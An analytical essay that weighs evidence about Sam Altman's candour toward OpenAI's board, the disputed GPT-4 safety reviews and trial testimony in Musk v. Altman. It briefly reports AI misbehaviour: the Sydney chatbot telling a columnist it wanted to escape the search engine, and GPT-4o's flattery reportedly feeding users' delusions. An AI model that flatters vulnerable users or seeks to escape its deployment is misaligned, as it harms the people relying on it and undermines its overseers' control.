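Interviews so long after the event are good evidence that several people remember such a call and that Altman would not contradict them when given the chance. They are much less reliable for exact words, because even a short, odd sentence that is easy to remember may change in the retelling. Notes made during the call would be far better evidence of the wording. Because the call came after the vote, nothing Altman said on it can have been a reason for firing him.

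The investors' recollections have a similar weakness. Some who fought for Altman's return now tell Farrow they would have worried more if they had known the full accusations. That may be true, but people often revise their account of a decision they have come to regret.

By the time of the interviews, Altman no longer described the trait as fixed. Marantz said on Offline that Altman admitted he had been too conflict-averse and promised to work on it. One prominent investor told Farrow that, since the firing, it seemed clear Altman "wasn't taken out behind the woodshed" to the extent necessary. Farrow concluded from such conversations that the trait now looks stable. Marantz thought Altman had mainly shifted towards what Silicon Valley calls founder mode, in which a chief executive keeps more control and worries less about pleasing people. That would reduce Altman's motive to tell people what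 they want to hear but also leave fewer people able to check him.

### What Altman and OpenAI said in reply

In the exchanges that thezvi, WNYC Studios and readers on Hacker News relay, Altman seldom denied a story outright. More often he said he did not remember it or interpreted it differently.

| Claim in the article | Evidence for it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that his allies were "going all out" against her reputation | Someone with knowledge of the conversation | Altman does not recall it |
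| Altman got the chief executive's title by secretly promising Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both thought it necessary | All three men confirm that a pact existed | Altman denies that it was a trade; Brockman calls it informal and "purely altruistic" |
| OpenAI recorded director Holden Karnofsky's vote against the for-profit conversion as an abstention | Notes from the time | OpenAI says several employees recall an abstention, and supplied the minutes |
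| Altman claimed to be a champion table-tennis player, then played badly | Office colleagues | Altman says it was probably a joke |

Altman's answers that he does not remember are hard to assess. Few people could reconstruct a conversation from several years earlier, and he must have had thousands. This is also the safest answer for a man about to go on trial, because no document can contradict it. thezvi rewrites one of these replies as "Altman *claims* he does not remember", which is fair, if limited, since nobody else can know whether he does. A flat denial would have been some evidence in his favour, so the lack of one is slight evidence against him.

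OpenAI gave a stronger answer about the Karnofsky vote, producing the minutes. But the article suggests that somebody altered those minutes after a lawyer warned that a dissenting vote might invite further investigation. The minutes show only what OpenAI wrote down, which nobody disputed. Karnofsky is also Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, so both sides have an interest in the dispute.

The pact is the best supported of the four claims, because the participants admit it. The directors later learned of it and were alarmed that their chief executive had in effect appointed a shadow board. By November 2023 Sutskever wanted Altman gone but Brockman did not, so even if the promise still held, its condition was not met.

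Altman sometimes revised an answer afterwards. Asked whether running an AI company carried "an elevated requirement of integrity", he said that many businesses could have a huge effect on society, good or bad. He later sent a written statement saying that the job demanded "a heightened level of integrity" and that he felt the weight of it every day. Farrow and Marantz printed both answers. The written statement is probably the position he was prepared to stand behind, though his first answer is probably closer to what he thought.

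### The blog post of 10 April

Four days after the article appeared, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco house at 3:45 in the morning. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. Altman published a long blog post later that day, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that someone had warned him the day before that it made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed the warning aside, but now thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives".

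The NonZero Newsletter took this as suggesting that the article had helped cause the attack. The evidence for that is thin. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* that the authorities attributed the attack to hatred of artificial intelligence. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, said the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier (Fortune, 2026). His interest in the subject therefore long predated the article, though the article could still have influenced the timing of the attack.

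Altman also apologised to the people he had hurt. He wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which had led to "a huge mess for the company".

This is a real concession, but it doesn't answer the directors' accusation that Altman had not been candid with them. A man who avoids conflict may well tell each side what it wants to hear, so he and the directors could be describing the same conduct. He does not say whether what he told people was true. He also does not say whether he behaved badly before the firing, when dealing with the directors, or after it, when trying to return. In the same post he took pride in refusing Musk sole control of OpenAI, so he evidently did not avoid every conflict.

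In the passages TheWrap quotes, Altman does not deny any particular episode in the article. It would be unfair to treat this as agreement, because he was writing within a day of an attack on his family's home, and Musk's lawyers would soon be able to question him under oath about anything he wrote.

The news site The Decoder notes that Altman compared the struggle for power in the AI industry to Tolkien's "Ring of Power." Marantz had found the same comparison in the founders' private correspondence.

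### Was the article fair?

thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found the article mostly fair and consistent with what he had previously reported about the firing. He judged it to be within the rules of "Bounded Distrust", the idea that serious news outlets rarely print outright falsehoods but may arrange true facts so as to mislead. His complaint was that the framing was sometimes more of a "gotcha" than he would like.

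The reporters asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on "existential safety", meaning the prevention of AI disasters that could end humanity. A company representative asked what the phrase meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." thezvi had some sympathy because the phrase is not a standard term, but he thought anyone speaking for OpenAI should have understood it. Marantz said on Offline that he and Farrow had asked the question several times, in several ways.

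An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the company's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as intended, was among its largest and best-equipped research programmes. He said it studied deceptive behaviour in models, as the old superalignment team had. thezvi answered that this work was useful for present systems but was not a serious plan for controlling far more capable ones. The representative's words were worth printing, but they could mislead readers into thinking that nobody at OpenAI worked on the problem.

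Other readers judged the article largely by what they already thought of Altman. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, said it made the case against trusting Altman "significantly more strongly", but he had been making that case since at least 2024. A reader on Hacker News complained that the reporters were too even-handed and never properly answered the question in their headline. Another said the article had made them like Altman "a lot more", because it showed him still making the important choices under great pressure. Farrow replied that this reaction was uncommon but legitimate, and that he had "strenuously designed" the piece to be fair. Remnick disclosed on air that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI.

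A more substantial defence of Altman is that OpenAI needed far more money than he had expected. When he proposed the project to Musk in 2015, he thought it might need up to a billion dollars. OpenAI's last funding round before the article came out raised $122 billion. Altman told the reporters that the founders had not foreseen how much computing power they would need. If so, anyone running OpenAI would have had to abandon some of the original promises, and would have needed to be good at keeping investors, safety researchers and governments on the same side. His supporters make a similar argument about the Pentagon contract he took on in early 2026, when Anthropic was refusing to drop its limits on military use. They say he took it so that a less careful company could not.

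Marantz accepted that the costs were real, but said private records show that the wish to drop the nonprofit structure was older and stronger than the costs can explain. Remnick suggested that research might have made Altman less afraid of AI. Marantz replied that Altman could have argued this but had instead redefined the danger, from machines that might wipe out humanity to something more like the Instagram algorithms that waste people's time.

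The defence works best for promises that changed over several years. It is weaker when Altman appears to promise incompatible things at once, as Microsoft executives say he did in a recent deal with Amazon. On the day OpenAI announced that deal, it also reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to some OpenAI models. The executives told Farrow that the Amazon product could not work without those models. OpenAI says it will build a system that avoids the conflict. If it can, the two promises were compatible, and Altman was taking a technical risk.

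## The disputed safety reviews of GPT-4

Most of the stories about Altman's honesty depend on people's memories of private conversations. Three of these stories concern safety reviews of GPT-4 and should be easier to check, because the review panel worked from written reports, but those reports are not public. People who retell the stories also tend to merge three accusations, any of which could be true without the others: that someone skipped a review, that Altman misinformed the directors, and that a model was unsafe.

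### A panel shared with Microsoft

The panel was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. It was separate from the board of directors that fired Altman. Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The paper is dated 26 October 2023, about three weeks before the firing.

According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the panel's procedures in 2021. They also agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, sometimes through adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then examined the finished product separately, when it could still add safeguards.

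DSB approval therefore covered a model and the precautions around it, not every product that used the model. Microsoft did not name the panel's members or explain whether the panel could stop a release. The membership matters for judging Altman. If he sat on the panel, he knew firsthand what it had approved, and a mistake about it is hard to excuse. Otherwise, he was relaying what others had told him.

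Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, said that the company's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. His comment appeared in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished in June 2024.

The panel may not have existed in its later form in 2022. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, but Microsoft's paper lists GPT-4 among the models that the Deployment Safety Board itself had reviewed. The procedures may have come before the formal panel, in which case the rules in 2022 may have been looser than the board's name suggests.

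### Three enhancements and one approval

In Keach Hagey's 2025 account, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises it, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey presumably means the end of 2022, shortly before Microsoft released its first GPT-4 product.

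According to Gizmodo's summary of Farrow and Marantz's article, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, and this turned out to be a misrepresentation when a director asked for the documentation. This is almost certainly the same episode that Hagey describes, with Toner as the director who asked. But a reader of Gizmodo's version could conclude that OpenAI had no approval for GPT-4 at all, which is a much more serious charge than lacking approval for two additions to it. Hagey's version is more specific and fits better with Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through review.

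This is the best of the three episodes for judging what Altman told the board, because a director compared his statement with a written record. In May 2024, Toner publicly accused him of, among other things, "misrepresenting things that were happening at the company", according to Fortune (2024). She had voted to fire him, so she had a decision to defend, but that doesn't affect whether the paperwork she asked for supports her.

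The summaries of Hagey's account and Gizmodo's report of the article include no response from Altman on this point. He could have believed that all three approvals had come through, or heard that one had and assumed the others had too. Without his exact words, it is also possible that he told the directors he expected approval and they misunderstood him to mean he already had it.

The panel may have rejected the other two enhancements or not yet reached them. If OpenAI held them back until the panel had decided, nobody skipped a review and Altman's only offence was what he told the directors. If OpenAI released them anyway, he misled the board about a safety rule that his company was breaking. Neither account identifies the enhancements, so outsiders cannot check them against OpenAI's releases.

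Toner evidently had to ask for the documents. In December 2023, a month after the firing, OpenAI announced an advisory group that would review safety reports and send them to the executives and the board. The executives would make decisions, which the board could reverse, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). Under this system, the directors in 2022 would not have had to rely on Altman's summary.

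### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Farrow and Marantz write that it contained an early version of ChatGPT and that Microsoft had not completed a required safety review. According to their account, which thezvi quotes, the directors found out when an employee pulled McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

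Hagey had published much the same story a year earlier. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays that version without naming the director and gives the model as GPT-4. Farrow and Marantz identify the director as McCauley and add an on-the-record witness, the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton, who told them, "It just was kind of completely ignored." He could have meant the breach or the requirement for a review.

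Microsoft has changed its account of the test:

- In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models".
- In June 2024 Shaw told The New York Times that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model.
- Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

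Madhyamam dates the confirmation to after the article's publication in April 2026. It may have come earlier, since Hagey had treated the GPT-4 test as fact a year before. Microsoft's first statement could be accurate, because a trial that began with older models in 2020 could have switched to a newer one in 2022. Shaw's denial contradicts the confirmation.

Kokotajlo's account was secondhand. He said that others had told him Microsoft lacked the panel's approval, and that some employees believed the model was GPT-4. AIChief reported that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB evaluated it. The claim that the review was skipped is now well supported by Campbell's testimony and Microsoft's reported confirmation.

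Microsoft skipped the safety review, but Altman's role is less clear. thezvi wrote in 2025 that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. Madhyamam's summary of the article conflicts with that, saying that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. It also says that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders at the time. Madhyamam's two claims can both be true only if the advice came from people below the leaders or the leaders did not know that Microsoft had ignored it.

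The accusation against Altman depends on when he learned of the test. If he knew by the time of the board meeting, he kept quiet about the fact that OpenAI's most important investor had broken a shared safety rule, which the directors of a nonprofit devoted to safe AI would have wanted to know. If he did not know, the problem was that an ordinary employee had learned of the breach before the chief executive. The coverage gives neither the date of the meeting nor any explanation from Altman.

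Whether the model was dangerous is a separate question. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have used the Bing chatbot, under its code name Sydney, months before it became notorious. Kokotajlo said the safety panel learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider release. In February 2023 Sydney told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine.

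If Shaw is right, a panel had approved the product before its most famous misbehaviour, the conversation with Roose, so a review in India might not have prevented it. thezvi argues that the India test was "not a trivial oversight" because its results entered the training data of later models, with plausibly permanent effects. But Roose's conversation was on the front page of a newspaper, and later models would have learned about Sydney from that coverage even if no one in India had used it.

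Campbell did not think the model posed a significant risk. She objected to the precedent because she wanted "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably" as the technology becomes more powerful. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the India deployment among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. The deployment was about a year old by November 2023, so it could at most have added to the directors' distrust.

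### What the lawyer said about GPT-4 Turbo

Murati told the story about GPT-4 Turbo under oath in a video deposition played to the jury on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she said "No", according to a report from The Verge carried by Techyes (2026). Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing".

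No account gives an exact date for the conversation, but it took place before Sutskever put Murati's screenshots of it in his memo in the autumn of 2023. Gizmodo's report on the article quotes Kwon's reply to Murati that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The lower-case "sam" suggests that Kwon typed the reply, which would make it a record from the time by the person best placed to know what he had said.

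It is less certain that a record of Altman's own words survives. Windows Central describes a screenshot in which Altman says that the legal team saw no need for a review. But Murati testified that she went to Kwon after speaking with Altman, so the screenshot may instead show her telling Kwon what she had just heard. In that case, there would be good evidence of Kwon's answer but only Murati's word for what Altman had told her. The exact wording matters because Altman would have made a false report if he said "legal has cleared it" when nobody had, but only a guess if he said "legal should be fine with it."

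Murati testified that Altman's statement was untrue, which several outlets summarised as her saying that he lied. It would be a lie only if he knew it was untrue. Kwon's word "impression" is compatible with a misunderstanding, though an employee might also use it to describe his boss's false statement politely. Altman could also have spoken to a different lawyer. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever in 2025, she asked whether he was sure Kwon had been general counsel at the time, and he could not remember Kwon's title. If somebody else was running the legal department by then, Kwon's answer would not establish what the department thought.

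Altman does not appear to have answered this claim in the coverage of the article. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether he always told the truth. Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times in ..." according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost anyone could truthfully say the same, so his answer doesn't help settle the claim about GPT-4 Turbo.

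Murati is a fairly credible witness on this point. She now runs a competing AI company, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). She called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had been asking him not to undermine her ability to do her job. She described a chief executive who made a safety decision harder for the person responsible for it. In the reported passages, she did not testify that the model was dangerous.

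Sutskever knew much less. Eddy asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he answered, "I don't know." He made his admission about secondhand knowledge when she next asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. The directors could still learn from his memo that Murati and Altman disagreed about what a lawyer had said, but Sutskever could not tell them whether OpenAI had bypassed the DSB.

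GPT-4 Turbo probably went through the DSB anyway. Murati made sure of it, according to Tokenfeed, a digest of other outlets' reporting. A digest is a weak source for such an important fact, and the panel's own file on the model would be far better. But the claim is plausible because Murati was in charge of product and safety work and had just learned that the supposed legal clearance did not hold up.

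### Separating the charges

The table sets out how far the evidence for each episode supports each of the three accusations.

| Episode | Did someone skip a review? | Did Altman misinform the directors? | Was the model unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Unknown; two of the three lacked approval | Yes, if Hagey's account is right | No evidence reported |
| India test, 2022 | Yes, Microsoft did | He left it out, but may not have known | Strange behaviour; Campbell saw no significant risk |
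| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Probably not | No such claim; he was speaking to Murati | No evidence reported |

Gizmodo merges separate charges when it calls the accusations about safety reviews "particularly damning" because of GPT-4o, a later model whose flattery reportedly contributed to delusions in vulnerable users. Those cases may be serious for OpenAI, but they are not evidence of what Altman told anyone in 2022 or 2023, and none of the three episodes concerns GPT-4o.

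The law firm that OpenAI's new board hired concluded that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", according to Fortune (2024). Even if that is right, the directors could still have objected to what Altman told them about safety reviews.

Musk's lawyers made a version of this argument to the jury through David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He said that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, and that it was also unacceptable for Altman to fail to give the board complete and reliable information.

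Schizer was giving an opinion about assumed facts, which he was not responsible for establishing. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far, which comes to at least 200 hours of work. He had never testified as an expert before. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about it to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

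He was right on this question, because a good outcome doesn't make an unreliable report reliable. Molo's assumptions are the weak point. Murati's testimony supports the claim that a false statement was made, but if she sent the model to the DSB, it was not released without a review.

Schizer's reasoning would still partly apply. Altman's statement would have removed the reason for a review if Murati had accepted it instead of checking with Kwon, and a board would want to know that. But this would be less serious than what Molo described, because the safeguard worked and Altman had made the statement to an executive who could check it.

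Neither Molo's assumptions nor the reported testimony settles whether the rules required a review of GPT-4 Turbo at all. thezvi, who assumed the model had bypassed the panel, called the decision to skip the review "not crazy" but thought it highly unacceptable to misreport the lawyer's opinion. Microsoft's description gives some support to the first judgment. It said reviews depended on capability thresholds, so a successor that was not much more capable than GPT-4 might not have needed one. In that case, Altman could have been right that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review and wrong only in claiming that the lawyers had said so.

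## Sworn testimony about why the board fired Altman

Murati described the GPT-4 Turbo episode at the trial of a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had failed to use a charity's assets for its purpose, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. Jurors could decide these claims without judging whether the board was right to fire Altman, but they heard from most of the people who had made or prompted that decision. The testimony came about a month after The New Yorker published the article.

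### Why a case about a charity turned to the firing

Musk's lawyers asked for OpenAI's documents on the firing long before the trial. In July 2025, magistrate judge Thomas Hixson ordered the company to provide them, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Eslinger's *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (2025) reported that Hixson agreed they were "relevant" to Musk's claims, which then included fraud.

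Musk argued that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and then broke that assurance. He said he was reacting to the same deceptive conduct that the board had noticed in 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) quotes Musk telling jurors that having someone untrustworthy in charge of AI was "a very big danger for the whole world". Former colleagues who had called Altman a liar could help Musk with both arguments.

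David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said that one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and that it may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reports. OpenAI's directors had tried to remove Altman, and most of them lost their seats within days. Musk could therefore cite the episode as a sign that the charity no longer controlled its own company.

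The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the subject narrow. She barred the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a witness for Musk's side, from discussing human extinction. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4* quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI." Jurors therefore heard a great deal about Altman's candour but little about the dangers that, in the directors' view, made it so important. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes her as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

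Jurors watched video depositions from Toner, McCauley and Murati, who did not appear in person. Lawyers had taken the depositions in 2025, according to Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The three women can't have fitted their answers to the article, because they testified before it existed. But Farrow and Marantz could read the parts of the depositions that the court unsealed in January 2026, and they may have interviewed some of the same people. Where the article and the testimony agree, both accounts may come from the same person. Testimony is still better evidence than an interview, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath and have to answer questions from the other side's lawyers.

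### What the directors said

Jurors watched Toner's deposition on 6 May. She said the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the directors' reasons included "his honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a longer version of her answer, taken from Business Insider, in which the reasons also include his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints to the board from two members of his inner management team about how he managed.

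The last of these is the most serious, since the board is supposed to supervise the chief executive. It is consistent with Hagey's story that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, when McCauley had not said so. It isn't clear from the quoted testimony whether Toner had that episode in mind.

Her clearest example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) for The Verge, but Business Insider reported that she first heard of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Altman didn't tell her in either account. Toner said this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

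Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time of the launch, gave similar evidence in person. She said the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". She can't have meant the entire board literally, because Altman and Brockman were also on it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times notes, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence. But on this point she agrees with Toner, who had been telling the story publicly since 2024.

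A chief executive does not have to clear every product with the directors, and nobody could be sure beforehand how popular ChatGPT would become. The launch is therefore better evidence that Altman left the board uninformed than that he lied to it, and Toner mainly used it that way.

Zilis also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear-energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She said it "felt super out of left field" to bet so much on an unproven technology. But the two men had told the board about their investments, so here she was questioning their judgement and their conflict of interest, not their candour.

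Jurors saw parts of McCauley's deposition the next day. She seemed nervous and at times spoke haltingly, according to Piedmont Exedra. McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns": Altman resisted oversight, he lied, and senior managers were worried about him. She said his behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

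She also said this mattered more at OpenAI than it might elsewhere because the company's structure, which was meant to resist pressure from investors, could work only if its leaders kept the board informed. She was "cautiously optimistic" about that structure when she joined the board in 2018. By 2023 she doubted that the nonprofit was really overseeing its for-profit arm, and she expected the stakes for AI safety to "get a lot higher".

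This makes the disagreement between thezvi and the writers who see an ideological struggle look less sharp, because a director could consistently hold both views. thezvi says the directors fired Altman for ordinary misconduct, and McCauley did complain about misconduct, but she thought it mattered so much because of what the company was building.

McCauley also testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonest behaviour. If that is true, replacing Altman's reports to the board with better paperwork would not have solved the problem. But she was passing on what others had told the directors, and in the reported testimony she names no one who copied him.

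Toner and McCauley both voted to fire Altman and lost their board seats over it, so they have a reason to defend the decision. They are still the best witnesses to what the directors were thinking. Their testimony is weaker evidence of whether the directors were right, because much of what the two believed about Altman's dealings with his executives came from Sutskever and Murati.

Their testimony supports the article on the main point. Farrow and Marantz found many small episodes and no single decisive one, and the two directors described their reasons the same way. Neither woman is reported to have said anything under oath as harsh as the unnamed board member's remark about "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. Lawyers don't usually invite that sort of judgement, so its absence may mean little, but the testimony doesn't show that the two directors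 share it.

### The two executives behind the complaints

The two managers Toner mentioned were almost certainly Murati and Sutskever. Khaleej Times reports that Murati's central complaint was that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite". She said he was "creating chaos", set executives against one another, undermined her as technology chief and was sometimes deceptive with her and others.

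The Reuters report in Khaleej Times says Murati accused Altman of creating the chaos. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says she accused Musk. That looks like a mistake, because an accusation against Altman fits the rest of her testimony and Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018.

The habit Farrow and Marantz describe most often is Altman telling different people contradictory things, and Murati is one of the few named people who experienced it directly. She testified that the problems continued after Altman came back, and that he made decisions slowly, avoided controversial ones altogether and told people what they wanted to hear. This fits Farrow's conclusion that the trait is stable. But she left in 2024, so her testimony can't show whether he changed later, as Marantz thinks he did to some extent.

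Murati's testimony helped Musk much less on whether the firing was justified. She had wanted Altman to stay, and she said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She thought the directors had handled the firing badly and tried to get them to explain themselves. That is hard to reconcile with reading the article as the story of a board acting on behalf of its most senior managers, since she was one of the two.

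Sutskever's evidence complicates Murati's position. He testified at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters. If he is right, the idea is unlikely to have surprised her. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, wrote that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story". She may have discussed Altman's removal with Sutskever without wanting it, or wanted it in principle but disliked how the directors did it. She could also have changed her mind once she saw that the company might collapse.

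Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. He confirmed his deposition testimony that he had written the memo and had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he also called the attempt to remove Altman a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw.

His wait for a board less friendly to Altman sounds calculated, yet he also said in the deposition that "the process was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Both can be true if he waited a long time for an opportunity and the remaining directors, after three others left, acted quickly so as not to lose it. That still reflects poorly on the board, because a year of thinking had apparently produced a document and a vote but no plan for the following Monday.

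Sutskever also testified that he had discussed Toner's possible departure from the board with Altman. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to do this, and said he had supported her removal "at least at one point".

This changes the story about McCauley a little. In Hagey's version, Altman invented McCauley's opinion to turn Sutskever against Toner. If Sutskever already disapproved of the article, the report about McCauley would still be false, but he may have needed less persuading. Or Sutskever may have only pretended to agree, since he was hiding his own plans from Altman and needed Toner's vote.

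Sutskever had a large financial interest in OpenAI when he criticised Altman. In the 2025 deposition, his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. At the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. Heath reports that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares when the board fired Altman. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between the firing and the trial, much more than the reported value of his stake, so he may have sold shares or the figures may count different things.

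His large financial stake in OpenAI makes his evidence against Altman more believable, because he had nothing obvious to gain by confirming in open court what he had written about Altman. His criticism of the board did suit OpenAI, but it also reflected on him, because he was a member of that board and had wanted Altman gone for longer than the other members are known to have. He also supported one of OpenAI's main defences against Musk by testifying that nobody had promised the company would always be a nonprofit.

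### Inexperience and the Anthropic connection

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, spent part of Sutskever's deposition asking who the outside directors were and how well they knew the company. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, kept objecting that this was irrelevant. Eddy replied that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. Musk had asked for that ruling, but it also gave OpenAI a chance to attack the people who fired Altman.

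Eddy asked Sutskever where Toner and McCauley lived, how often he saw them and whether they came to board meetings in person. Sutskever believed Toner lived at least partly in Washington. He had not dealt with either of them often in 2023, and thought neither had attended every meeting in person, though he was less sure about McCauley. They seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, but he found this hard to assess.

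Sutskever's answer that the board was inexperienced "in board matters" was more damaging, because he had voted with the other directors. Their conduct gives it some support, since they gave investors almost no warning and had no public explanation ready. Still, McCauley had been a director for five years. Sutskever probably meant that the directors had never handled anything like the removal of a famous chief executive, which would be true of most boards. Their inexperience helps to explain why the firing failed, but it is not a reason to think that Altman had been honest with them.

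Eddy also tried to connect the board to Anthropic through a chain of acquaintances. Toner had once had links to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as had Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's links to the organisation.

Toner's article and the merger talks with Anthropic during the Blip were more direct connections. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director most supportive of a merger. A reader could reasonably wonder whether she had preferred Anthropic all along.

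There is little evidence for that motive. The merger proposal came after the vote, when OpenAI had no permanent chief executive and its employees were in revolt. When Eddy asked whether Anthropic had contacted any director that November, Sutskever said he had heard speculation but "nothing definitive" apart from the merger talks. He also did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Above all, Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger, so it can't explain his own vote, which the outside directors needed.

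The connection could still have influenced how Toner judged what she heard, as could a quarrel over her article. Altman's critics at OpenAI and the people who left to found Anthropic knew one another and shared many worries about him, which is a reason to look for evidence outside this group, such as the written exchange with Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo.

### What Nadella and Altman said

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on the same day as Sutskever. Nadella said he had not known about the firing in advance and had been "pretty surprised, to say the least". He thought a director should have contacted him first, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He called the whole affair "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News.

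He also said that he had asked the directors for specifics and could not get a clear answer. He assumed there "must have been some jealousies or communications or what have you", according to The American Bazaar. Lightcap's memo about a breakdown in communication was a similar guess, also made without a clear answer from the directors.

Nadella had a good deal at stake, since Microsoft was a defendant and in 2023 had put another $10 billion into a company that depended heavily on Altman. But his complaint is easy to believe, because Murati also had to press the directors for a fuller justification. Their experiences are strong evidence that the board failed to explain itself, even in private, to people whose support it needed.

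The directors' failure to explain the firing is little evidence about the reasons themselves. By then they had a 52-page memo, and they chose not to give their reasons, whether to protect Murati or because lawyers told them not to. But Nadella's testimony does undermine any suggestion that he and Microsoft heard the accusations in November 2023 and backed Altman anyway.

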